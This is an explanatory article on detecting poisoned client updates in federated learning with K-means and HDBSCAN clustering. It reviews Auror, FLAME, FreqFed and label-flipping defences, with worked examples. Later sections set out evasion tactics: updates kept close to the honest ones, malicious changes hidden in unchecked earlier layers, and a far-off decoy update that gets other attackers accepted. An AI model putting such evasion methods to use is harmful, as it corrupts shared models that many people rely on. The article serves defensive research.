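# Detecting Poisoned Client Updates in Federated Learning by Clustering: K-means and HDBSCAN

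## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held separately by many participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current model, they train it on their own records, and they send back only the new weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to rate the credit of small firms, according to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

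Because the server cannot inspect clients' data, a client can send it a poisoned update, one designed to damage the shared model or plant a chosen behaviour in it. One family of defences looks for such updates by clustering. In each round, the server groups similar updates and discards those it judges malicious. Some of these defences use K-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups, each around its average. Others use HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and leaves the remaining points unassigned. Both methods face the difficulty that honest clients also differ from one another, sometimes a great deal. Neither method labels the groups as honest or malicious, so the server still has to decide which one to trust.

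### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each of these clients splits its data into small batches and runs ordinary gradient descent, nudging the weights after every batch in the direction that lowers its own error. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ returns its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$. The server then takes an average in which a client with more data counts for more:

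$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. The result becomes the starting model for the next round. A "client update" can mean the new weights or the change from $w_t$.

Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks can fail, but it works better when the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit-recognition models. The average performed badly when the models started from different random weights, but had a lower error than either model when they started from the same ones. Federated averaging gives every client the same starting weights in each round, which also makes it reasonable to compare clients' weights number by number.

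The weighting by $n_k$ has a hole in it, since the server learns $n_k$ only from the client. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attack that consists of misreporting this figure. Suppose 99 honest clients hold 500 examples each and a hundredth client claims 49,500. That one client now supplies half of the average. Work on poisoning therefore usually gives all clients the same weight, as do Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, a defence built on HDBSCAN:

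$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i$$

In this formula, $W_i$ is the model from client $i$, $G_t$ is the new shared model, and $n$ is now the number of clients instead of the number of examples. The drawback is that an honest client with 5,000 examples gets no more weight than one with 50.

### Clients whose data differ

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's dataset is like a small random sample of the whole. Real clients' data are rarely like that, because a phone holds one person's photos and typing. Non-IID datasets differ in distribution, for example in which classes each client holds. McMahan and colleagues note that in the non-IID setting, a client's error on its own data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error on everyone's data. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*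 that nobody, including the server, would know if the data were IID, because the data are private.

Researchers mostly simulate the differences by dividing up a public dataset, usually in one of two ways. The first gives each client a fixed share of one class. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) splits the clients into as many groups as there are classes, $M$. Each example goes to the group matching its class with probability $q$ and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-q)/(M-1)$. With 100 clients, ten digits and $q = 0.5$, half of the fives go to the ten clients in one group, and each other group gets about 5.6%. Setting $q = 0.1$ makes the data IID. Nguyen and colleagues use a variant with a scale from 0% (IID) to 100% (each client sees a single class), so the same number means something slightly different in the two papers.

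The second way draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. A parameter α controls the unevenness. As α approaches zero, each client ends up with one class, and as α grows, the clients' mixes become identical. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used this method in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* to test federated averaging on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each and no attackers. In the most uneven settings, plain averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled data.

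Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, describe a version of the Dirichlet split that works class by class instead of client by client. Five clients might receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of the images of one class, so clients differ in how much data they have as well as in what kind. Their overview of published experiments treats α values of 0.1 or less as extreme, values up to about 1 as moderate, and 100 or more as nearly IID. They warn that a split with a single fixed α mainly changes class proportions and omits much of the variation found in practice, so results based on it can overestimate accuracy and stability. Models tend to train more slowly and less steadily on splits along real boundaries, such as handwriting grouped by writer. The warning matters for work on poisoning because Zhang and colleagues found that fixed-share and Dirichlet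 splits are the two main kinds used there.

### Poisoned updates and the threat model

Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse across the board or stop it from learning, while a backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, often ones that carry a mark called a trigger. In *FLAME*'s experiments on CIFAR-10 with no defence in place, the model's accuracy was 92.2% without an attack and 46.7% under an untargeted attack. Under a backdoor attack it was still 89.8%, but the model gave the attacker's answer on 81.9% of the trigger inputs. A server with its own test data could notice the untargeted attack by checking accuracy, but would probably miss the backdoor.

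Attacks also differ in where the attacker intervenes. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by changing labels, and may then train normally. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training process or edits the resulting weights directly. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, consider model poisoning the more serious threat because data poisoning can only act by changing the weights. Many backdoor attacks combine the two.

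For a clustering defence, this second distinction may matter more than the first. An attacker who only corrupts data has to accept whatever update the training produces, while one who controls the weights can choose how far the update lies from the honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues concede that this second kind of attacker can make a poisoned model arbitrarily hard to detect. However, an update very close to the honest ones also has less effect.

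The usual threat model gives the attacker full control of fewer than half the clients, including their data, their training and the updates they send, but no control of the server or the honest clients. In stricter versions, the attacker also knows which defence the server runs. Malicious clients must be a minority in every round, which is a stronger condition than being a minority of all clients. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least half of those picked are malicious in about 36% of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues tested *FLAME* with changing participation, but they drew 60 to 90 clients from a pool with 25 attackers, so the attackers could never reach half.

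On the other side, the server sees the shared model and every client's update in every round. It has no access to the training data, does not know how many clients are malicious, and has no label that says who is honest. (Some privacy schemes hide individual updates and reveal only their sum. A server that clusters updates cannot use those schemes as they stand, and Nguyen and colleagues designed an encrypted version of their defence for this reason.)

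An odd update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with odd data, and no algorithm can tell which in every case. If honest clients may differ without limit, any update could be honest. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) states formally that no meaningful guarantee of robustness is possible without assuming a bound on how much the honest clients' data differ.

### The filter and how researchers measure it

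A clustering defence works as a filter between the clients and the average. It has four steps:

1. Represent each update as something the server can compare, such as its vector of weights or the angle it makes with each of the other updates.
2. Group the updates with a clustering algorithm.
3. Label the groups, that is, decide which to trust and which to reject. Most defences assume here that the majority is honest.
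4. Aggregate what remains, usually with the equal-weight average over the accepted clients only.

K-means and HDBSCAN are used in the second step. That step does not determine the outcome of the third, even when a paper presents the two as a single operation.

Two measures describe the finished model. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate, which *FLAME* calls backdoor accuracy, is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Cao and colleagues leave out trigger inputs whose true class is the attacker's target, because a correct answer on them would count as a successful attack.

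Two further measures describe the filter itself. The share of attackers caught is the fraction of the round's malicious clients that the server rejects. The share of honest clients wrongly rejected is the fraction of the round's honest clients that it rejects.

Papers do not always use these definitions, and the names can mislead. *FLAME* reports a "true positive rate", which normally means the share of attackers caught, but its formula gives the share of rejected clients that were malicious. In one experiment with 40 attackers among 100 clients, Nguyen and colleagues report 95.2% on this measure, and also that every accepted client was honest. So the filter caught all 40 attackers and also rejected two of the 60 honest clients. Under the usual definition, 95.2% would mean that about two attackers got through.

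Measures of the model, such as attack success rate, reveal little about how well the HDBSCAN filter works, because *FLAME* has other defences. It also shortens overly long updates and adds random noise to the average, which can stop an attack even when the clustering fails. In one test, 80 attackers among 200 clients varied their updates to bridge the gap to the honest ones. The attack succeeded on every trigger input when the filter was used alone and on none with the whole defence, although most of the clients the filter rejected were still honest.

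Rejecting honest updates harms the model even when nobody is attacking. Cao and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with uneven data ($q = 0.5$) and no attackers. With plain averaging, the model misclassified 16% of the test images. It misclassified 24% with the trimmed mean and 25% with the median, two rules that discount extreme values in each weight. With Krum, which keeps only the one update closest to its neighbours, it misclassified 54%. Cao and colleagues attribute all three increases to the rules leaving out some honest updates. Krum is an extreme case, since a clustering filter normally keeps many updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that existing robust rules can fail to converge when clients' data differ, even without attackers.

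Federated averaging leaves clients out of every round without necessarily harming the model, and McMahan and colleagues saw diminishing returns from adding more clients beyond a certain point. But their method selects clients at random, so every client has a chance to take part. A filter rejects clients for being unusual, and a client with unusual data is likely to be unusual again in the next round. If three clients in a hundred hold nearly all the examples of some class, a filter that keeps rejecting those three will produce a model that has learned very little about that class. Nguyen and colleagues note that a defence which always forms two groups and discards the smaller one will remove honest clients whenever there is no attacker.

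Variety among honest clients also makes attackers harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, once with IID data and once with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. On the uneven Dirichlet data, only *FLTrust* kept an average accuracy of around 80% against model poisoning, and the next best defence averaged about 66%. *FLTrust* relies on a small clean dataset that the server collects itself, but the usual threat model does not include such a dataset.

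## Turning client updates into points that can be compared

Before a server can cluster client updates, it has to turn each one into a point. A neural network stores its weights in matrices, and the server writes out every client's matrices in the same order as one long list of numbers, or vector. The point has one coordinate per weight, which means about 22,000 for a small digit recogniser, 11 million for the image-recognition network ResNet-18, and 20 million for the word-prediction model on which Nguyen and colleagues tested *FLAME*. The clustering algorithm works only from the positions of these points, so it can separate a poisoned update from the honest ones only if the server's choice of coordinates and distance measure places them apart.

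### Distance and angle

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ with $p$ coordinates each, it is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{p} (a_k - b_k)^2}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors:

$$c(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k b_k}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

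Suppose one client sends $(3, 4)$ and another sends $(4, 3)$. Their Euclidean distance is 1.41 and their cosine distance is 0.04. If the second client multiplies its update by ten and sends $(40, 30)$, the Euclidean distance rises to 45.2, but the cosine distance is still 0.04.

Attackers often scale up an update so that it dominates the average, and cosine distance alone cannot detect this. Nguyen and colleagues cluster by cosine distance anyway, then shorten any accepted update that is longer than the median. Euclidean distance can miss a poisoned update that is as short as the honest ones but points in a harmful direction.

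### Full weights or changes

The server can compare either the new weights that clients return or the changes from the previous shared model. This choice greatly affects cosine distance but not Euclidean distance, where the shared model cancels out when one client's vector is subtracted from another's.

Let the previous shared model be $G = (0, 0, 10)$, and let two clients make the changes $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. The changes are at right angles, but the clients' full weights, $(1, 0, 10)$ and $(0, 1, 10)$, are only 8° apart because both consist mostly of $G$. If $G$ were ten times longer, the angle would be 0.8°.

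Shrinking all the distances by the same factor would not matter much, since near points would still be near and far points far. But full weights also bring length back into the comparison. Write each client's weights as $W_i = G + u_i$. When the changes $u_i$ are short compared with $G$ and roughly at right angles to it,

$$c(W_i, W_j) \approx \frac{\|u_i - u_j\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2}$$

So the cosine distance between full weights behaves like a squared Euclidean distance between the changes. If the first client in the example multiplies its change by ten, the angle between the full weight vectors rises from 8° to 45°, but the angle between the changes stays at 90°.

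The *FLAME* paper is inconsistent about whether it clusters updates or full models. In the text of the extended version, Nguyen and colleagues describe cosine distances between "model updates" and argue that scaling up an update does not change them. In the algorithm, however, each client returns its whole local model, and the server computes cosine distances between those models. The server subtracts the previous shared model only in the later shortening step, so the argument about scaling does not strictly hold for the algorithm as written. Clustering full models may even help the defence, since it makes a scaled-up attack easier to spot.

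Other defences mix the two. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, add two cosine distances. The first compares clients' full weights, counting the output layer more heavily (for example, 1.5 times), and the second compares the directions in which those weights have moved across rounds.

### Distances across millions of weights

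A Euclidean distance adds up one squared difference for every weight. When there are very many small, independent differences, they average out, and all the points end up almost equally far apart. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image models, restates the classical result that, for vectors of random, normally distributed numbers, the length divided by $\sqrt{d}$ approaches 1 as the number of coordinates $d$ grows. The spread of the lengths themselves stays at about 0.7 however large $d$ is, so they are around 10, give or take 7%, with 100 coordinates and around 1,000, give or take 0.07%, with a million.

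Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, state the problem in terms of relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and the nearest point divided by the distance to the nearest:

$$\frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}$$

This ratio tends to zero as $d$ grows, under a condition that random vectors like those above satisfy. Huang and colleagues recommend adding Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, because its gap $D_{\max} - D_{\min}$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$ while the Euclidean gap stays roughly constant. However, Manhattan distances grow like $d$ and Euclidean distances like $\sqrt{d}$, so both gaps shrink at the same rate relative to the distances.

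Their experiments fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, they scored each client by how far its update was from the rest and removed the highest scorers. They tested this against a backdoor attack that keeps its updates short and trains on unusual images. The attack success rate was 54% with Euclidean distance alone, 65% with Manhattan and 67% with cosine, compared with 55% for plain averaging. Combining all three distances reduced it to 3%.

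Distances in high dimensions lose contrast when the differences between points are independent from one coordinate to the next, but an attack that moves many weights in a consistent way can still stand out. *SplitOut* (2023) studied split learning, in which client and server each train part of one network, and found that Euclidean distance easily separated honest gradients from malicious ones despite the high dimension.

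An attack is easier to detect when it changes a larger share of the vector. Suppose honest clients differ at random in every weight and an attack shifts 1,000 weights by one standard deviation each. In a model with 22,000 weights, this raises the squared distance between an attacker and an honest client by about 2.4 times its normal spread, which is noticeable. In a model with 11 million weights, the same shift raises it by only about a tenth of the normal spread. The main reason to reduce the vectors before clustering them is that such a small change is hard to detect.

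The best distance also depends on what the coordinates represent. *MARS* (2025), for example, computes backdoor scores for each model. Euclidean and cosine distance caught only about a third of the attackers when applied to these scores, while a distance that ignores the order of the scores caught all of them.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original coordinates with a few new ones. The server subtracts the average update from every update. It then finds the direction along which the updates vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Each client's new coordinates are its positions along the first few of these directions. PCA keeps the largest differences between clients, whatever causes them, and discards the rest.

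With 20 clients, the points differ in at most 19 directions, even if the model has 11 million weights. Keeping all 19 would preserve every Euclidean distance exactly, so the distances would still lack contrast. The server can improve the contrast only by discarding some of these directions.

Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach*, apply PCA to the model weights before running HDBSCAN because they consider cosine similarity unreliable in so many dimensions. Their defence lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 3% for all four attacks they tried. But it also repairs the shared model after averaging, and their comparison removes the two repair steps in turn, not the PCA, so how much PCA contributed is unclear from these results. *STAR-FL* (2026) applies PCA to the changes in the last layer only and then runs K-means.

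### Selected layers

The last layer of a classifier has one output neuron per class, and the weights leading into that neuron determine the class's score. Many defences examine only this layer. The argument for this comes largely from label flipping, an attack in which malicious clients relabel one class as another and then train normally.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, had one client train ResNet-18 on its CIFAR-10 images twice, first honestly and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. They compared the two resulting changes, each divided by the learning rate:

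| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, poisoned | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Cat and dog neurons only | 23 | 64 | 115° |

The honest and poisoned versions of the whole update are nearly identical, but in the weights that feed the cat and dog neurons, they point in partly opposite directions. The output layer accounts for less than one part in 10 million of the whole update's squared length, so even a large change of direction in that layer barely affects the whole update.

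Jebreel and colleagues also used PCA to plot updates from many clients in two dimensions. In a digit recogniser with 22,000 weights and IID data, the 30 poisoned updates among 100 stood apart even when the plot used whole updates. In ResNet-18, with 6 attackers among 20 clients, the poisoned updates stood apart only when the plot was limited to the output layer. When the clients' data followed a moderately uneven Dirichlet split (α = 1), only the cat and dog neurons of ResNet-18's output layer gave a clear separation.

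The server does not know which classes an attacker has chosen. Jebreel and colleagues select the two output neurons whose weights changed most in total across all clients, because they expect attackers and honest clients to keep pushing these weights in opposite directions while the others stabilise. An earlier defence in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) keeps only the weights connected to the class under attack, so the server has to know that class or try every one. *AntiFLipper* (2025) keeps the whole last (classification) layer, compares each client's change with the median change, and also checks the accuracy that the client reports. *FL-Defender* (2022) also uses the last layer, for backdoors as well as label flipping, but warns that many of its weights are unrelated to the attack.

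All of these methods discard the earlier layers, which contain most of the model's parameters. That is reasonable for attackers who only flip labels, because training on flipped labels detectably changes the output neurons. But an attacker who controls the weights directly could submit an honest-looking last layer and put the malicious changes in the earlier layers, which these methods do not check. *SRFed* (2026) avoids this gap by reducing every layer to a projection and joining the results. However, its proof that the clustering works assumes that honest and malicious models differ by a non-negligible amount that grows over time.

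### Low frequencies in FreqFed

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*, borrow a tool from image compression. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. Apart from scaling, the amount of wave $k$ in a list $x$ of $M$ numbers is

$$X(k) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} x(m)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (2m+1)}{2M}\right)$$

The coefficient for $k = 0$ is the sum of the list. Coefficients with low $k$ capture slow trends along the list, and those with high $k$ capture rapid alternation. The list $(5, 5, 1, 1)$ becomes $(12, 5.2, 0, -2.2)$. Reordered as $(5, 1, 5, 1)$, it becomes $(12, 2.2, 0, 5.2)$. For a matrix, the transform runs along both rows and columns.

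In each round the server does the following:

1. It transforms each client's full weights into a square matrix of coefficients.
2. It keeps the coefficients whose row and column numbers, counted from zero, add up to no more than half the side of the matrix. With 100 rows, that is 1,326 of 10,000 coefficients, or about an eighth.
3. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients from the coefficients it has kept.
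4. It runs HDBSCAN on those distances, accepts the largest cluster and averages the accepted clients' original weights equally.

With the usual scaling, the transform preserves all distances and angles, just as rotating a map preserves the distances between towns. Any gain must therefore come from what the server discards, as with PCA. *FreqFed* keeps far more coordinates than PCA usually does. For the CIFAR-10 model with 2.7 million weights, it keeps an eighth, which is still more than 300,000. These coordinates also still contain the shared model, because the server never subtracts it.

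Fereidooni and colleagues choose low frequencies because most of the energy in a model's weights lies there and because neural networks learn low frequencies first. The second reason is weaker because it concerns how smoothly a network's output varies with its input, whereas *FreqFed* measures how smoothly the weights vary along the rows and columns of a matrix. The order of neurons within a layer is largely arbitrary, and a different order gives different frequencies, as the four-number example shows. However, all the clients share one order because they start from the same model.

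*FreqFed* still performs strongly in tests. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious, a backdoor attack succeeded on every trigger input without a defence and on none with *FreqFed*. Main-task accuracy with *FreqFed* was 91.9%, compared with 92.1% when there was no attack. Under an untargeted attack by 49% of clients, accuracy was 10.0% without a defence, 68.7% with *FLAME* and 77.1% with *FreqFed*, which was almost the same as with no attack. Unlike *FLAME*, *FreqFed* does not shorten updates or add noise, so its results reflect its filter more directly. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the transform, because the two defences also set up HDBSCAN differently.

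*FreqFed*'s advantage against backdoors is smaller than the paper suggests. In one comparison, Fereidooni and colleagues call it the only defence that worked on all three datasets, but their table also shows a 0% attack success rate on all three for *FLAME* and two other defences. *FreqFed*'s accuracy was at most 0.9 percentage points higher than *FLAME*'s.

They also tested attackers who know about the defence. Some trained with a penalty for low-frequency coefficients that differed from a clean model's. The filter still stopped the backdoor, but it was tested only with evasion at 30% of the attacker's objective. Others kept replacing their low-frequency coefficients with clean ones during training. That backdoor failed even without a defence, which suggests that it needed the low frequencies, but this attack did not test the filter.

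### Honest differences in the same coordinates

Poisoning and normal variation among honest clients often affect the same coordinates, so reducing the vectors does not reliably separate the two. *GShield* (2025) notes that non-IID data give honest updates a high variance. This variance can look like an attack because of the arithmetic of the output layer.

For each training example, the error at the output neuron for class $i$ is

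$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. A negative error pushes the class's score up, and a positive error pushes it down. Suppose the model gives a photo of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". An honest client produces errors of −0.4 for cat and 0.3 for dog. An attacker who has relabelled the photo as a dog produces 0.6 and −0.7. Now take an honest client who has only dogs, and a dog photo to which the model gives 0.3 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The errors are 0.3 and −0.4, with the same signs as the attacker's. The weight changes are not identical, because they also depend on the features of the photo, but both clients push the cat score down and the dog score up.

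Jebreel and colleagues saw this effect when they gave each of 100 clients examples of only one digit. Four of the ten clients who held sevens relabelled them as ones. In the plot of the selected output neurons, the clients grouped most visibly by the digit they held. The honest clients formed a separate cluster for each digit, and the four attackers formed a cluster right next to the honest clients who held ones.

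Fereidooni and colleagues, by contrast, report that HDBSCAN in *FreqFed* put the honest clients together and that the backdoor never succeeded, even with one class per client on CIFAR-10 and up to 49% of clients sending nearly identical poisoned models. They suggest this is because honest models all move towards the same objective while poisoned ones learn something new. Another possible reason is that *FreqFed* compares full weights across the whole model, where differences between classes matter less than in two output neurons.

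PCA is especially prone to this problem because it ranks directions by variance. Suppose there are 100 clients. Half hold mostly one kind of data and their updates lie at +10 on the first coordinate, while the other half lie at −10. Twenty of the clients, ten from each half, are attackers, who lie at 2 on the second coordinate, while everyone else lies at 0. The variance is 100 on the first coordinate and 0.64 on the second. If the server keeps only one component, it retains over 99% of the variance but discards the coordinate that separates the attackers perfectly. The clients then form two groups, each with 40 honest clients and ten attackers. Keeping more components could restore the second coordinate, but the server has no labels showing which component reflects an attack and which reflects another difference in the data.

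## K-means with two clusters, and why differing client data defeat it

K-means is one of the simplest ways to group the updates once the server has turned them into points. The server chooses the number of groups, $k$, in advance, and defences against poisoning commonly set $k = 2$, with one group for honest clients and one for attackers. This can work well when the honest clients have similar data, but when their data differ, K-means may instead separate two kinds of honest client and place the attackers in the larger group.

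### The objective and the two steps

K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \|x - \mu_j\|^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $\mu_j$ is its centroid, the average of its points. Checking every grouping is out of the question, since there are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ ways to divide 100 clients into two groups. The algorithm instead starts from $k$ guessed centroids and alternates between two steps:

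1. Assign each point to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the points now in its cluster.

Neither step can increase $W$, so the process always settles. It may not settle on the best grouping, so software usually runs the process from several starting guesses and keeps the result with the lowest $W$.

Suppose the server has reduced each update to a single number. Six honest clients lie at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and two attackers lie at −2 and −1.9. With starting guesses of 0.2 and 0.8, K-means runs as follows:

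| Pass | First cluster | Second cluster | New centroids | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −1.9, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.66 and 0.8 | 5.71 |
| 2 | −2, −1.9, 0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −1.3 and 0.6 | 2.94 |
| 3 | −2, −1.9 | 0 to 1.0 | −1.95 and 0.5 | 0.71 |

A fourth pass changes nothing. Both guesses were in the middle of the honest clients, but K-means still separated out the attackers. A server that keeps the larger cluster would accept all six honest clients and reject both attackers.

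### Auror

*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) used K-means in this way to defend a forerunner of federated learning. In that system, each user computes gradients (numbers that show how each weight should change to reduce the error), adds random noise to them for privacy, and sends them to a server. The attackers can tamper with their training data but do not edit the gradients directly.

Auror does not cluster whole updates. It clusters the users again and again, one weight at a time:

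1. For each weight, the server runs K-means with $k = 2$ on the gradient values that the users send during the first ten passes over the data.
2. If the two centroids are farther apart than a threshold α, the server keeps that weight as an "indicative feature". (This α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.)
3. For each indicative feature, the server marks any cluster with fewer than half the users as suspicious.
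4. The server treats a user as malicious if that user falls in suspicious clusters for more than half of the indicative features.
5. The server removes the malicious users and trains the model again on the rest.

Shen and colleagues tested Auror on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each test had 30 users. Each attacker filled its dataset with copies of images from one class and labelled them as another, for example sevens as eights.

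| | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Images per user | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Accuracy with no attack | 86% | 84% |
| Attack success, 30% malicious, no defence | 96% on average | 79% and 61% in two attacks |
| Accuracy lost, 30% malicious, no defence | 24 points on average | 9 and 10 points |
| Attackers detected, 10–30% malicious | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success with Auror | below 5% | below 5% |
| Accuracy lost with Auror | 0 to 3 points | 0 points |

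When attackers relabelled sevens as eights on MNIST, Auror found 64 indicative features, all in the last layer. The two honest users closest to rejection each fell in suspicious clusters for three of those features, far below the limit of half.

Attackers could evade detection by poisoning less of their data. With 20% of MNIST users malicious and 14% of each attacker's data poisoned, Auror detected none of the attackers, and the model misclassified 34% of fives as threes. Shen and colleagues count this as a failure for the attacker because the success rate is relatively low and overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points. But a model that misclassifies a third of one class would be unacceptable for many purposes.

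Auror assumes that honest users' gradient values share a distribution. If they do, a wide gap between two centroids is a sign of poisoning. But Shen and colleagues report no test in which honest users held different kinds of data. Only the attackers had unusual data, and in the main tests each held a single class, so the tests don't show how Auror would have treated an honest user with a single, correctly labelled class. Poisoning does have a detectable effect of its own, since Auror still caught every attacker on MNIST when only a fifth of each attacker's data was poisoned.

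The threshold α has a related problem. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for GTSRB, and say that the right value depends on the distribution of the training data, which the server cannot access in federated learning.

Differences between users' data can also make the vote in step 4 miss attackers. Suppose only 60 weights are indicative features, and the attackers are in the minority on all of them, so Auror removes them. Now suppose differences among the honest users make another 100 weights indicative, and the attackers are in the majority on those. The attackers are now in the minority on only 60 of 160 features, or 38%, so Auror accepts them.

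### Three honest clients with different data

Three more honest clients now join the eight on the line. They hold a kind of data that the others lack, and their updates lie at 10, 10.1 and 10.2. That makes eleven clients, nine honest and two malicious. Auror clusters the values of one weight at a time, so this example also shows how it handles a single feature.

To give K-means the best possible chance, start it from the correct answer, with the attackers in one cluster and all nine honest clients in the other:

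| Pass | First cluster | Second cluster | Centroids | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2, −1.9 | 0 to 1.0; 10 to 10.2 | −1.95 and 3.7 | 185.0 |
| 1 | −2, −1.9, 0 to 0.8 | 1.0; 10 to 10.2 | −0.27 and 7.83 | 70.4 |
| 2 | −2, −1.9, 0 to 1.0 | 10 to 10.2 | −0.11 and 10.1 | 9.7 |

Even when K-means starts from the correct grouping, it moves away from it on the first pass. The centroid of the nine honest clients is at 3.7, where there are no clients, and most of the ordinary honest clients are closer to the attackers' centroid. After two passes, the attackers share a cluster with the first six honest clients, and the grouping stops changing. This grouping is also the best possible two-way split by the K-means objective, so trying more starting points would not help.

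The server now keeps the larger cluster, whose eight members are both attackers and six of the nine honest clients. The filter has therefore caught 0% of the attackers and wrongly rejected 33% of the honest clients. Plain averaging would have been better for the shared model, because it would have diluted the two attackers' updates among those of nine honest clients instead of six.

Without the two attackers, K-means puts the first six clients in one cluster and the remaining three in the other, with $W = 0.72$. The server again rejects these three honest clients.

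### Separate causes of the failure

When K-means has to merge two groups of sizes $a$ and $b$ whose centroids are a distance $d$ apart, the sum of squares rises by

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\, d^2$$

The eleven clients form three natural groups, so K-means with two clusters has to merge two of them. Merging the two attackers with the six ordinary clients adds $\frac{12}{8} \times 2.45^2 = 9.0$ to the sum. Merging the two honest groups adds $\frac{18}{9} \times 9.6^2 = 184$. K-means chooses the merger that adds less, regardless of which clients are malicious. The best two-way split would isolate the attackers only if they lay beyond about −10.6, which is farther from the ordinary clients than the unusual honest clients are. Attackers can therefore avoid being isolated without imitating any honest client, as long as they are less unusual than the most unusual honest group.

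K-means fails in this example because the number of clusters is preset and the honest clients form more than one group. Only the second cause comes from non-IID data. The preset number would do no harm if there were always exactly two groups, and unusual clients would do less harm if K-means could give them their own cluster.

K-means with $k = 2$ always returns two clusters, even when the data are IID and there are no attackers. Seven honest clients spaced evenly from 0 to 1.2 are split into groups of four and three, so a server that keeps the larger group rejects 43% of them. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection and cite Auror as an example, which is not quite fair because Auror acts only on weights whose centroids are more than α apart. When honest users have similar data, a well-chosen α should leave few such weights or none. This safeguard weakens when their data differ. In the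 example on the line, the centroids are 9.6 apart without the attackers and 10.2 apart with them, so nearly any threshold gives the same result in both cases.

**Clusters of similar spread.** K-means draws the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centroids, however widely each group is spread. This suits two groups of similar width and often cuts into a wide group next to a tight one. Suppose six honest clients lie at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and three attackers lie at 13, 13.1 and 13.2. The correct grouping has $W = 70.0$, but K-means can reach 42.2 by cutting the honest group in two:

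- first cluster: 0, 2, 4, 6
- second cluster: 8, 10, 13, 13.1, 13.2

The second cluster is larger, so the server accepts all three attackers and rejects four of the six honest clients. Attackers can make their updates nearly identical with any kind of data. The failure also depends on non-IID data, which spread the honest updates out.

Because K-means squares each distance, one remote point can end up in a cluster by itself. K-means found both attackers among the first eight clients. If a third attacker joins and sends an update at 100, the best grouping puts that decoy alone in one cluster and all the remaining updates in the second. The server then rejects the decoy and accepts the updates from the other two attackers. This trick also works on IID data. It fails if the server compares only the directions of updates or limits their lengths before clustering.

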